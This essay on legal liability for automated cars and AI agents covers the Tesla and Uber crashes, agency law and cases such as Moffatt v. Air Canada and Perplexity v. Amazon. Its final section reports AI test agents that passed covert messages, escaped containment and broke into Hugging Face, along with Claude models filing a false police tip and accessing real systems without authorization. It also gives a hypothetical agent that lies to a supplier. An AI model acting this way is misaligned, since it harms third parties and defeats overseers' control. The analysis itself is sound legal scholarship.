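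Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash. He was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, and the company says that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was accelerating. Florida law requires juries to judge a design by the technology that existed when the manufacturer built the product. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may then hit it.

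That argument is stronger against automatic braking than against the other two proposals. Keeping Autopilot off unsuitable roads would have meant enforcing a limit that Tesla had already written into the manual, and would not have required the car to overrule its driver in an emergency.

The plaintiffs' weakest point is causation. Their experts conceded that McGee might have looked for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. The plaintiffs argue that Autopilot had made him complacent, and the jury had to decide how likely that was because nobody can know how he would have driven without it.

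Tesla may do better on the punitive damages. The plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which does not require carelessness, but Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on punitive damages, says they make no sense when the manufacturer met industry standards and someone else was mainly to blame. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash.

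Even if the appeals court allows some punitive damages, it may have to decide whether a driver's fault should reduce them. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Tesla counts only its own share of the compensation, which would limit the punitive award to $127.71 million. If the court counts the whole $129 million, the cap is $387 million and the jury's award stands. Tesla gives the example of a company that is 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss. The company would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages if the cap ignored the other party's fault.

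The example does show an odd result, but reducing a manufacturer's punishment in line with its share of the fault would also be a problem, because a manufacturer whose product attracts reckless users would pay less for ignoring them. Tesla also says that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of compensation it owes, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

### The safety driver in Tempe

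Courts treated the people involved very differently after an earlier death in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. It had also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

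The board found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone for much of the trip, and named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor supervision of its safety drivers as a contributing factor. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

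The contrast with *Benavides* comes partly from the difference between criminal and civil law. A civil jury can assign a company 33% of the fault, but a criminal court cannot divide guilt by percentage. Prosecutors have to choose whom to charge, and it is much easier to prove what one person was doing with a phone than to show that a corporation's many small decisions amounted to a crime. Uber's employee was convicted, while the company quickly paid members of Herzberg's family to settle their civil claims.

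### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, a person who had little control over it may absorb the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane they had mostly been monitoring. Later accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

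Vasquez fits Elish's description fairly well. Uber chose the software, turned off the automatic braking and left one person to watch an empty road for hours, which people do badly. With the other safeguards gone, almost any software failure would become the safety driver's failure too. But Vasquez had a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, and the board thought that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. Elish's idea works better as an explanation of why only Vasquez was convicted than as an argument that she was innocent.

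McGee fits less well. He had chosen to speed, he had ignored a long series of warnings, and nothing prevented him from braking. He also didn't take all the blame, since the jury made Tesla pay for its part in the crash and added punitive damages. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, said on a Bloomberg podcast that Tesla had avoided responsibility until then because "the driver was the scapegoat", according to a transcript that Tesla attached to its motion. That may be a fair description of the earlier cases, but it understates McGee's own fault.

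Still, his case supports part of Elish's argument. When a manufacturer automates nearly everything but leaves the driver with the duty to watch, the driver's legal duty stays the same but becomes much harder to perform. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, a report covering 467 crashes, 13 of them fatal, the US regulator NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to keep drivers engaged. A driver who stops paying attention is to blame, but so is a manufacturer that expects this and does little about it, and a jury that can divide fault can assign some to each.

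### Britain: pay the victim first

British law separates the question of who compensates the victim from that of who was at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the people who are hurt. Those people do not have to prove that anybody was careless or that the car was defective. The person in the driver's seat can claim too. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

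However, the insurer can pay less if the victim was partly at fault. It owes nothing to a person if the accident happened only because they carelessly let the car drive itself when that was inappropriate. The policy can also exclude an owner who tampered with the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with safety and criminal responsibility. Before a car can count as self-driving, the government must authorize it, and a company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", must take responsibility for how it drives. If the car breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine the company, order changes or withdraw the authorization.

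The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, that person has committed no offense. The user-in-charge is still responsible for things like insurance, and must take over when the car signals them to. The car has to give enough warning, but a user who ignores the signal loses the immunity. For journeys with nobody in charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the car.

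The 2024 Act became law in May of that year, but most of it needs further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Interface notes that there is little evidence yet on whether the arrangement compensates victims quickly or gives companies good incentives.

British law would not have excused McGee. Autopilot required constant supervision, so he would have been treated as an ordinary driver. If his car had been authorized as self-driving, he could legally have looked for his phone, although pressing the accelerator would probably have counted as taking back control. British drivers must have unlimited cover for injuries to other people, so in either case the victims could have claimed from an insurer and been paid without a jury first deciding how much of the blame was Tesla's.

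### Who gets the ticket?

California has faced a smaller version of the same problem. Its traffic law assumed that every car has a driver, so when police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, a law passed in 2024 has allowed police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The company must report the notice to the state's motor vehicle department, which decides whether the company's cars may stay on the road.

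The notice is not a fine, so its immediate effect on a company is milder than that of a ticket on a driver. But the company's software may make the same illegal turn in every one of its cars, and a regulator who sees a pattern in the notices can act on the whole fleet, where a ticket addresses only one driver's conduct.

### Grading AI agents like cars

Interface proposes five levels for AI agents, modeled on those for cars, to decide how far liability should move from users to developers. An agent's level would depend on how wide a range of tasks it handles, whether the user or the agent decides when and how to act, and which outside tools and websites it can access. Agents at Levels 1 and 2 do narrow tasks under close supervision, while a Level 5 agent decides and acts with hardly any human involvement.

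Responsibility is less clear at the middle levels of automation. In Interface's summary, responsibility starts to move towards developers at Level 3, but Interface's comparison with the British Act groups Level 3 with the levels at which the user is still in charge. This is a fairly serious problem because many agents work at these middle levels, planning for themselves and occasionally stopping for approval.

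Interface would use the levels mainly to help courts decide how much care to expect from each party. It suggests that Level 5 agents may be risky enough for strict liability, but that strict liability might not apply to Level 4 agents with built-in checks, such as asking the user to approve plans and payments. To protect victims, Interface would often hold everyone on the developer's side jointly responsible, from the company that trained the model to the one that wrote the software around it.

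The comparison with cars has limits, some of which Interface acknowledges. A car's one task is to reach a destination without hitting anything, and traffic law defines in detail how to do that properly. An agent told to "increase sales" might write advertisements, change prices or email customers, and no comparably detailed rules cover most of this. No authority has tested the agent and certified that it can do these things unsupervised, so the user has to judge whether it is safe to leave alone.

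A self-driving car hands control back at a definite moment, but an AI agent may ask for approval of one payment, make the next ten by itself and start another agent to handle refunds, all in one afternoon. It would be hard to assign that agent a single level of automation, since the user controlled some actions and not others. A court would do better to use the agent's logs to determine who controlled the action that caused the harm.

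Grading could also create new moral crumple zones. If an approval button keeps an agent at a lower level, a developer has a reason to add buttons whether or not users read what they approve. Claude Code users already approve nearly every action it asks about. The British rule on handovers would partly address this problem, because a request to take over must give the driver enough time to respond. Applied to agents, the rule would mean that an alert at 3 a.m., or the fortieth approval request in an hour, does not pass responsibility to the user.

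Insurance seems the part of the British system most worth copying, and it does not depend on the levels of automation. It works for cars because every driver must have it and insurers have long experience of what crashes cost. Most users of AI agents are not required to have insurance, and insurers would struggle to price cover for an agent that could cause harms as different as flooding a building and defaming a competitor.

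Narrower agents would be easier to insure. The one that controlled the shop's boiler had a definite task, and insurers already know what burst pipes cost. If the heating company had been required to insure it on British terms, the tenant downstairs could have collected the full $40,000 from the insurer immediately. The insurer, the developer and the shop owner could then have argued about who should have watched for frost.

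## Whose agent an AI agent is

Before the British government authorizes a self-driving car, a company has to take responsibility for how the car drives. No comparable rule covers an AI agent that buys advertising space or promises a customer a refund, so lawyers turn to agency law, which sets out when one person's acts count as another's. Agency law makes an employer pay for a driver's carelessness and holds a company to the contracts its sales staff sign. It assumes that whoever does the work is a person with one boss at a time, and neither is true of an AI agent.

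### How one person comes to act for another

American courts often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of agency law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Under its definition, agency begins when one person, the principal, indicates that another, the agent, should act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. The agent then owes the principal loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a buyer sent to get 100 widgets for $10,000. If the buyer finds them for $9,000, the buyer may not bill the principal $10,000 and keep the extra $1,000.

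An agent has actual authority to do what the principal asks and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the job to require. Suppose a shop owner tells an assistant to send a document overnight for up to $100, without naming a courier. The assistant may choose a $95 service over a $75 one if the more expensive service seems more reliable. An assistant who pays $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to cover the extra $50.

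Apparent authority protects outsiders who can't see the principal's private instructions. If the owner introduces the assistant to a supplier as the shop's buyer and then privately forbids any order above $500, the supplier can still hold the owner to an order for $900. The supplier's belief in the assistant's authority must come from something the owner said or did, so the assistant's own claims are not enough.

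An employer is usually liable for an employee's accidents and other wrongs if the employee was acting within the scope of employment. A delivery driver who speeds between stops is within it, even if the employer has forbidden speeding, but one who borrows the van for a weekend at the beach is probably outside it. Customers are not usually liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, such as a plumber with their own business, because they do not control how the contractor works.

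### Why a program counts as an instrument

An AI agent is not a legal agent under the Restatement, because only a person or an organization with legal rights and duties can be one. A program can't agree to anything, own property or pay damages. The Restatement calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways that neither the designer nor the user anticipated. The user faces the same legal consequences as with any other faulty instrument.

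This can help users when the agent harms someone, even though it sounds harsh on them. An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has committed a wrong. If a shop's human marketing assistant carelessly publishes a false claim about a rival, the rival can sue both the assistant and the shop's owner. If an AI agent publishes the same claim, there is no careless employee, so the rival has to show that the owner was careless.

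*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes two negligence claims against the user. Negligent selection means choosing an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor it properly. If the AI agent delegates parts of the job to other agents, Gabison and Xian think a claim against the user is more likely to concern supervision. Both claims are harder to prove than vicarious liability, so an owner who replaces an employee with software may leave the rival worse off.

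Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. A court could then perhaps find that an agent had broken a duty and make whoever was responsible for the agent pay, but it would still have to decide who that was.

### The refund that Air Canada's chatbot promised

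In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to defend itself by treating its chatbot as a separate agent. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. It linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and later applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

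Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page of the site less than another.

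The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply, and the dispute ended. The decision does not bind other courts, but the airline's argument was weak anyway, because Air Canada would also have been liable if a human ticket agent had given the same careless answer.

Moffatt was the chatbot's user, but the chatbot was acting for the airline. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Cheong and co-authors, gives a similar example in which a traveler tells Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a flight to Seattle for under $300. In agency terms, the traveler is at most the third party on the other side of the deal, even though the agent appears to serve them. So typing the request does not by itself make someone responsible for what the agent does.

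### When software signs a contract

Two laws older than modern AI cover contracts made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, is in force in every US state except New York, which has its own statute. Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in 2000. Both use the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing it at the time.

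A café's stock program that reorders coffee when supplies run low is an electronic agent. Under UETA, two programs can make a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms, so the café can't refuse to pay just because no human clicked "buy". E-SIGN has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable" to the party to be bound. Baker McKenzie reads this clause as letting courts decide when attribution is appropriate.

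UETA goes a little further by attributing an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which the seller can prove in any way, such as by showing that the order came through a secure login. The official comments say that a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, which they describe as a tool. That settles the café's case, but not the question of whose tool an AI agent is when a developer, a deployer and a user all influence what it buys. The drafters expected some difficulty of this kind, since their comments mention that future programs might act "autonomously, and not just automatically" and suggest that courts could adapt the definition.

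The phrase "legally attributable" leaves open whether an owner is bound by an order that exceeds a spending limit. Suppose the café's owner sets a limit of $500 and the program orders $5,000 of coffee. A human buyer would have had no actual authority to place that order, and the seller could enforce it only if the owner had made the buyer appear to have authority. But if the program is the owner's tool, the seller can argue that the order came from the owner's account and that the owner is responsible for any private settings. Treating software as a tool may therefore bind the user to more than agency law would.

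Ordinary contract law softens this result. A buyer can usually get out of a contract made by serious mistake if the seller knew or should have known of the mistake, and a roaster who normally sends this café $300 of coffee might well have suspected one. UETA also lets individuals undo some errors they make when dealing with a seller's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. That rule covers a person's own slip, such as typing an extra zero, but does not obviously cover a mistake by the person's software.

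Attribution is harder still if someone else caused the mistake. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, warns that hidden instructions on a web page could trick an AI agent into buying things its user did not ask for. Although the user chose the agent and gave it a card, both the user and the seller may be innocent, and neither statute specifies which of them should bear the loss.

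### The shop owner's campaign

In step 3 of the earlier example, the shop owner connects the business's card and tells an AI agent to "increase sales". Suppose the agent spends $800 on advertising space on a local news site. Advertising is an ordinary way to increase sales, so a human assistant with the same instruction would probably have had authority to buy it. The owner owes the $800, and under E-SIGN and UETA it doesn't matter that nobody at the shop read the order.

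Suppose instead that the agent spends $40,000 on the screens at a football stadium, when the shop takes in $10,000 a month. No sensible assistant would think the owner wanted this. The stadium would say that it received a properly submitted order and a valid card. The owner's best answer is that nobody had told the stadium the agent could spend so much, and that the stadium should have called to check such a large order. This argument is more convincing if the stadium knew how small the shop was.

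The two statutes concern transactions, so they do not decide whether the owner is liable for the false claim about the rival's raincoats. The owner can't argue in defense that the agent published the claim independently, because in law there is no independent agent to blame. The better defense is that the owner took reasonable care in choosing and checking the agent.

If an AI agent copies a photographer's picture into an advertisement, the photographer does not have to prove carelessness. A court that treats the agent as its owner's tool may treat the copying as the owner's, even though the owner never chose the picture. A recent case about shopping on Amazon makes that reasoning a little easier to apply.

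### Amazon and the shopping assistant

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop for its user. Amazon's lawyers told Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (October 2025) to keep the agent out of Amazon's store and to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Perplexity responded publicly that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", meaning an assistant or employee who acts for you, Customer Experience Dive reported.

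In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agent, the Assistant, out of Amazon accounts. She did not accept that a user's permission to enter a site automatically extends to the user's AI agent. The appeals court suspended her order on March 17, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

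According to a Reuters story on Stockopedia, one appeals judge suggested at the June hearing that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself. The court rejected that view on August 4, holding that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person" and that the user is the one who enters Amazon's site.

The court relied heavily on how the software works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals for using an AI agent to shop.

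Perplexity had compared its product to an employee, but it won because the court refused to treat the product as a person. Its victory is narrow, because the judges wrote that they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, including tort claims (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that the result might change if an AI agent had more autonomy or contacted a website directly from the developer's servers.

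This makes the ruling a poor guide to blame in general. Someone who clicks on every link and someone who types "buy me a coffee machine" both count as the visitor if the browser runs on their own computer. If the same browser ran on the developer's servers, the user might not count as the visitor, despite having contributed just as much. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, compares the case to *Cablevision*, in which customers counted as making the recordings because they pressed the button. He expects courts to look closely at what developers do to help, and to hold them responsible when that help passes a limit that is still unclear.

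Winning may also move the risk from Perplexity to its users. If they are the ones visiting Amazon, they may also be the ones breaking its terms of service. The court said in a footnote that Amazon can still set such terms. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's AI agent, Muse, and told its users in a message that customers had agreed to Amazon's conditions.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something inconsistent with what its own servers did, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). A mistake about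 those servers could matter a great deal because the ruling depended on what they did.

### When the developer outranks the user

Courts can easily call an AI agent the user's tool when only the user directs it, but usually several parties do. The developer trains the model and often gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. A deployer may add more. When these conflict with the user's request, the agent generally follows the developer's instructions, whereas a human agent is expected to put the wishes of the person they represent first.

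*Agents Aren't Agents* considers several ways of assigning the roles of principal and agent. If a person asks ChatGPT to find cheap flights, nobody is dealing with a third party, so there is no agency relationship. If a hypothetical literary agency called LitAI uses AI to pitch a new author's book to publishers, the author is the principal, the company is the legal agent, and the AI system is only the company's tool. That arrangement seems the most natural for a company that sells a service, but it fits less well when someone rents a general-purpose agent for tasks the developer never hears about.

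The kind of instruction that overrides the user matters. Most developers forbid their agents to help with crimes, but that doesn't make the developer the principal, because a human agent must also refuse unlawful orders. A hidden instruction to prefer certain sellers is more serious. The Regulatory Review describes how a developer can use prompts and tools that the user never sees to steer a shopping agent towards retailers that share revenue with the developer.

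Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls developers with this kind of influence "shadow principals". She argues that they fall outside the existing categories, so courts have no clear basis for imposing some of the duties that would protect users and third parties. She would adapt the duty of loyalty to take account of them. (The problem disappears when an AI agent acts during a developer's own tests, since there is no user to compete with.)

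### The winch operator with two bosses

Agency law has an old rule called the borrowed-servant doctrine. If one employer lends a worker to another and the worker injures someone, the employer who controlled the particular act is liable.

The best-known American case is *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909). A contractor was loading cases of oil onto a ship. Standard Oil supplied the winch and the man who ran it, and the contractor's crew signaled to him when to raise and lower each load. He lowered one at the wrong moment and injured Anderson, a longshoreman working for the contractor. Standard Oil argued that the winch operator was working for the contractor at the time. The Supreme Court held that he was still working for Standard Oil, because it had hired him, paid him and could dismiss him, and the crew's signals were information rather than orders.

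A user's prompt to an AI agent resembles those signals in some ways. The developer built the agent, keeps it running and can switch it off, while the user says what is needed and when. But a user can also give the agent real orders, such as telling it to lie, so a strict reading of the doctrine, which would make the developer liable for almost everything, goes too far. The doctrine is more useful if a court applies it to each act separately.

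Suppose the shop owner asks a shopping agent for a coffee machine costing less than $500. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that finds an item at $425 and $450 and buys the more expensive one because the agent's developer has a deal with that seller. Say the developer earns a $20 commission. To make room for the new order, the agent also cancels an earlier one with a local supplier. It falsely says the machine from that earlier order arrived broken, which costs the supplier $60 in return shipping.

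| What the agent did | Who controlled it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Bought a machine for under $500 | Owner | Owner must pay the seller $450 |
| Chose the seller at $450 over the one at $425 | Developer | Developer should repay the owner $25 |
| Lied to the supplier | Depends on the instructions | Owner or developer owes $60 |

The owner still has to pay the seller because the purchase was within the limit. If the agent had been a human buyer, the owner could also have demanded the $20 commission, and might have been able to cancel the purchase if the seller knew the commission was secret. The owner would have to argue that the developer has a duty similar to a human buyer's. The owner would also have to find out about the cheaper machine, which the agent never mentioned.

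The developer controlled the lie if it instructed the agent to move orders to its partners by any means, and the owner controlled it if the owner typed "get out of the old order, say whatever you like". The case is hardest if neither mentioned lying and the agent came up with it. The Restatement suggests allocating liability to the employer who was in the better position to prevent the injury. Here that is probably the developer, which could have trained the agent not to deceive people, whereas the owner had no reason to expect a lie. An owner who had seen the agent lie before would have a weaker case for avoiding liability.

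Judges applying the doctrine have long found it hard to say which employer controlled a worker at a given moment, and some now hold both liable. Like other forms of vicarious liability, the doctrine also depends on the worker having been negligent, and software can't be negligent. A court could therefore use it only to help decide whose conduct to examine.

### A software company as the employer's agent

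In *Mobley v. Workday*, a judge has allowed a claim that treats the developer as the employers' legal agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes and before anyone at the company had opened his file, according to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026). In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Federal employment discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer.

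In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to proceed. She rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates for employers. But she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. She thought the software was taking part in the decision, unlike a spreadsheet that just sorts applicants by a rule the employer has typed in.

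This reasoning fits the idea that blame moves towards the developer as others do less. Here the employers are the deployers, and the more of the decision they leave to Workday, the more Workday looks like their agent. The employers don't necessarily escape liability, since a principal usually remains liable for what its agent does in the delegated job. Mobley, a third party who had no say in the arrangement, can then sue Workday as well as the employers.

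The theory applies only under statutes that mention agents, so it would not help a rival shop with a defamation claim. It also seems to give less weight to control than the Restatement does, since a company that sells the same screening tool to thousands of employers takes few detailed orders from any one of them.

The court is still far from deciding whether Workday's software discriminates. On May 16, 2025, the judge let the age claims go forward on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants (Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025)). In the latest major ruling, on June 22, 2026, she allowed claims under California law, even for applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).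 She struck out the plaintiffs' new theory that Workday was itself the employer, because she had not given them permission to add it.

### Does agency law suit AI agents?

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) propose using agency law as a list of problems for engineers to prevent, including agents that exceed their authority, serve somebody else or hide whom they represent. They don't want courts to treat software as a human agent. Developers already train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl point out that an agent could be all three in the usual sense and still buy the $450 machine, so they would add loyalty to the user.

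They also think that software can sometimes control an agent better than the law controls people. An AI agent often deals with a shop or a bank through an API, an interface that accepts only certain requests. A payment API can block any payment over $500, whereas the threat of a lawsuit may not stop a human buyer from overspending. An agent could also explain its plan before acting, so the user can catch mistakes.

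Spending limits would have stopped the $5,000 coffee order but not the developer's favoritism, since both coffee machines cost less than $500. An explanation would help only if it mentioned the cheaper offer. A developer that earns commissions has little reason to build an agent that mentions cheaper offers unless the law requires it or customers demand it.

*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that comparing AI agents to human agents is risky because people may trust an AI agent as they would a lawyer or a broker. Agency law keeps human agents loyal by threatening their money and reputation, which software doesn't have. An AI agent can't be a "subagent" of the developer either, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests ahead of the developer's. That leaves the company providing the AI agent as the only plausible legal agent, with full responsibility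 for what its system does, but its terms of service may limit what users can recover.

The deterrence argument is weaker than it looks. Employers have to pay for their employees' wrongs partly because many employees couldn't pay, and partly because employers can respond by training or supervising them better. A developer can also respond to liability, even if its model can't. Divided loyalty is also less unusual than the paper suggests. In many states, a real estate agent may represent both the buyer and the seller if both agree after learning of the conflict. A developer could similarly disclose its commissions and ask for consent, though a line deep in the terms of service should not count.

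Gabison and Xian find other gaps. Agency requires agreement on both sides, and an AI agent can't consent. It may also behave differently when the user rephrases the same request, so it is hard to say what it "reasonably understands" its authority to be. Many scholars therefore prefer to treat AI failures as product defects and make developers strictly liable, since users often can't easily notice a fault and may be unable to fix it. Developers object that a general-purpose agent has too many uses for them to estimate the risk. Gabison and Xian suggest that users and developers could divide the risk by contract once courts or legislators have clarified who is liable by default. They also note that more autonomous agents look less like goods and more like services, for which negligence and vicarious liability may be better suited.

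The software's lack of consent is a good reason to doubt that it can owe anyone loyalty, but a poor reason to deny a remedy to the supplier who lost $60, who would not care whether a human buyer had agreed to the job. Courts could reasonably apply the rules on authority to purchases, consider control when outsiders are harmed, and look to the developer for loyalty, without deciding that an AI agent is a legal agent.

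The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, would make such cases easier to prove. Consumer AI agents would have to keep records of what they did and would need the user's documented permission, which would have a defined scope and which the user could withdraw. An owner who had set a $500 limit could then show that the agent had exceeded it. That should help in a dispute with the developer, but it would help less against the seller unless the seller could see the limit before accepting the order.

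## Harm that no user asked for

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. Because no user was involved, under the simple hypothesis OpenAI would bear all the blame, and California is suing the company on roughly that basis. But the laws that best fit a break-in require intent, and probably nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to break in.

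### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It gave each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent had to exploit to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the agents with weaker safeguards than its public products to find out what the models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet. Some of the 898 tasks may have had no solution, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

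Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another inside OpenAI's systems and a way onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers, using login details exposed online and previously unknown security flaws, and took some private data and credentials. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and later into a research cluster at OpenAI.

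METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. The attackers seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. Most already had the answer to their task, but they believed the program would reject it unless they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were found, so the break-in could not have raised any agent's score.

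The numbers are approximate because the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. But they also found agents that joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their task. One agent, quoted by OpenAI, reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and weighed this against its goal of finding a solution, which could be used as evidence against a human hacker who had written the same thing.

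### Incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's models have also done things in tests that nobody requested. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. The website marked the tip as spam and did not forward it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Knowingly giving the police false information is a crime in Pennsylvania, but nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the tip when the model sent it.

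In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to third parties' real systems. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and later found a fourth from January. Anthropic initially explained that it had mistakenly told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner.

On that account, Claude was like a security tester whose employer sends them to rob a mock bank but gives them the address of a real one. Most people would blame the employer. The comparison fits OpenAI's agents less well, since some of them recognized that Hugging Face was a real company with no connection to their task. In both cases, though, the developer set the task, ran the agent and was responsible for containing it.

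### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then refused to give his office detailed information about the incidents.

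There were several warnings before the attack:

- In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board. They decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials, blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the affected system.
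- By July 8, OpenAI had resumed the evaluations, and the agents had made a new message board.

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Even if that is true, it is a weak defense in a civil case, because the law generally treats what employees learn at work as known to their company. OpenAI has a better argument about June 27, when staff looked at the problem and made a judgment. A judgment that turns out badly isn't always careless, though this argument is harder to make after the outage.

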